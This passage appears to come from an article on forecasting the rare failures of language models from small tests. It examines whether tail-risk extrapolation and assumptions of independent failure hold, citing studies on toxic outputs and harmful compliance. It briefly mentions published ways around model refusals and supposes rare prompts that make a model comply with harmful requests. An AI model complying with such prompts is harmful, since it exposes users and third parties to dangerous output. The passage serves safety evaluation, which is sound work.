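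Two other assumptions matter more. The line must stay straight well beyond the tested range, and the test prompts must come from the same population as the real ones. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change their behavior, for example because somebody publishes a way around a model's refusals. Their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the tests, while real ones can be millions of times as large.

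A later test on real prompts was much less favorable. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, used prompts labeled toxic in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was about 60 times too low.

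Such errors can arise even when the test prompts are a fair random sample. Suppose one prompt in 100 million is of a kind that usually makes a model comply with a harmful request. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about 100. The line describes only the kinds of prompt in the test, so it would miss this risk. Schwarzer and Niekum found that when the tail really is straight, the method tends to forecast slightly too much risk, so its most dangerous errors come from missing a whole cluster. They propose training models so that their riskiest scores follow the line more closely. On the toxic prompts, this training cut the squared error of the forecasts to about a third of its original value.

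*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a better result, but from an easier test. The paper used 309 harmful requests, each paraphrased 25 times, and found that a random 30% of the paraphrases gave reliable forecasts for the other 70%. With a random split, almost every request would have had paraphrases in both groups, so the forecasts rarely involved a new kind of request. The forecasts also covered a group only 2.3 times as large as the one they were based on.

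### When independence is good enough

Estimating the average number of failures doesn't require assuming independence. A company can calculate the average yearly cost of small, reversible mistakes by multiplying the number of runs per year by the failure rate and the cost of each mistake.

Assuming independence is also safe for estimating the chance of at least one failure when that chance is small, because the true chance can never exceed the sum of the separate risks, as with the steps of a run. For 20 runs with a 0.1% risk each, independence gives 1.98%, and the true chance can be at most 2%. This holds only if 0.1% is the right risk for those runs.

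Nguyen and Fithian make a similar defense of assuming independence in METR's time-horizon estimates. METR's standard method fits each agent's success curve as if all its runs were independent. Nguyen and Fithian call that assumption "certainly wrong" but add that the curves may still be right. A curve can show the correct average success rate at each task length even if runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. But such runs provide less evidence for the curve than independent runs would, so a margin of error that counts every run separately would be too narrow. METR also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that one family cannot dominate the estimate.

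Engineers can sometimes build a system so that independence is a reasonable approximation. Butler and Finelli accept the assumption of independence for physical failures in redundant computers that are electrically isolated, shielded from the environment, and have separate housings and power supplies, but not for design faults. Likewise, running two agents on separate servers protects against a broken disk, but not against mistakes that come from a shared model or shared instructions.
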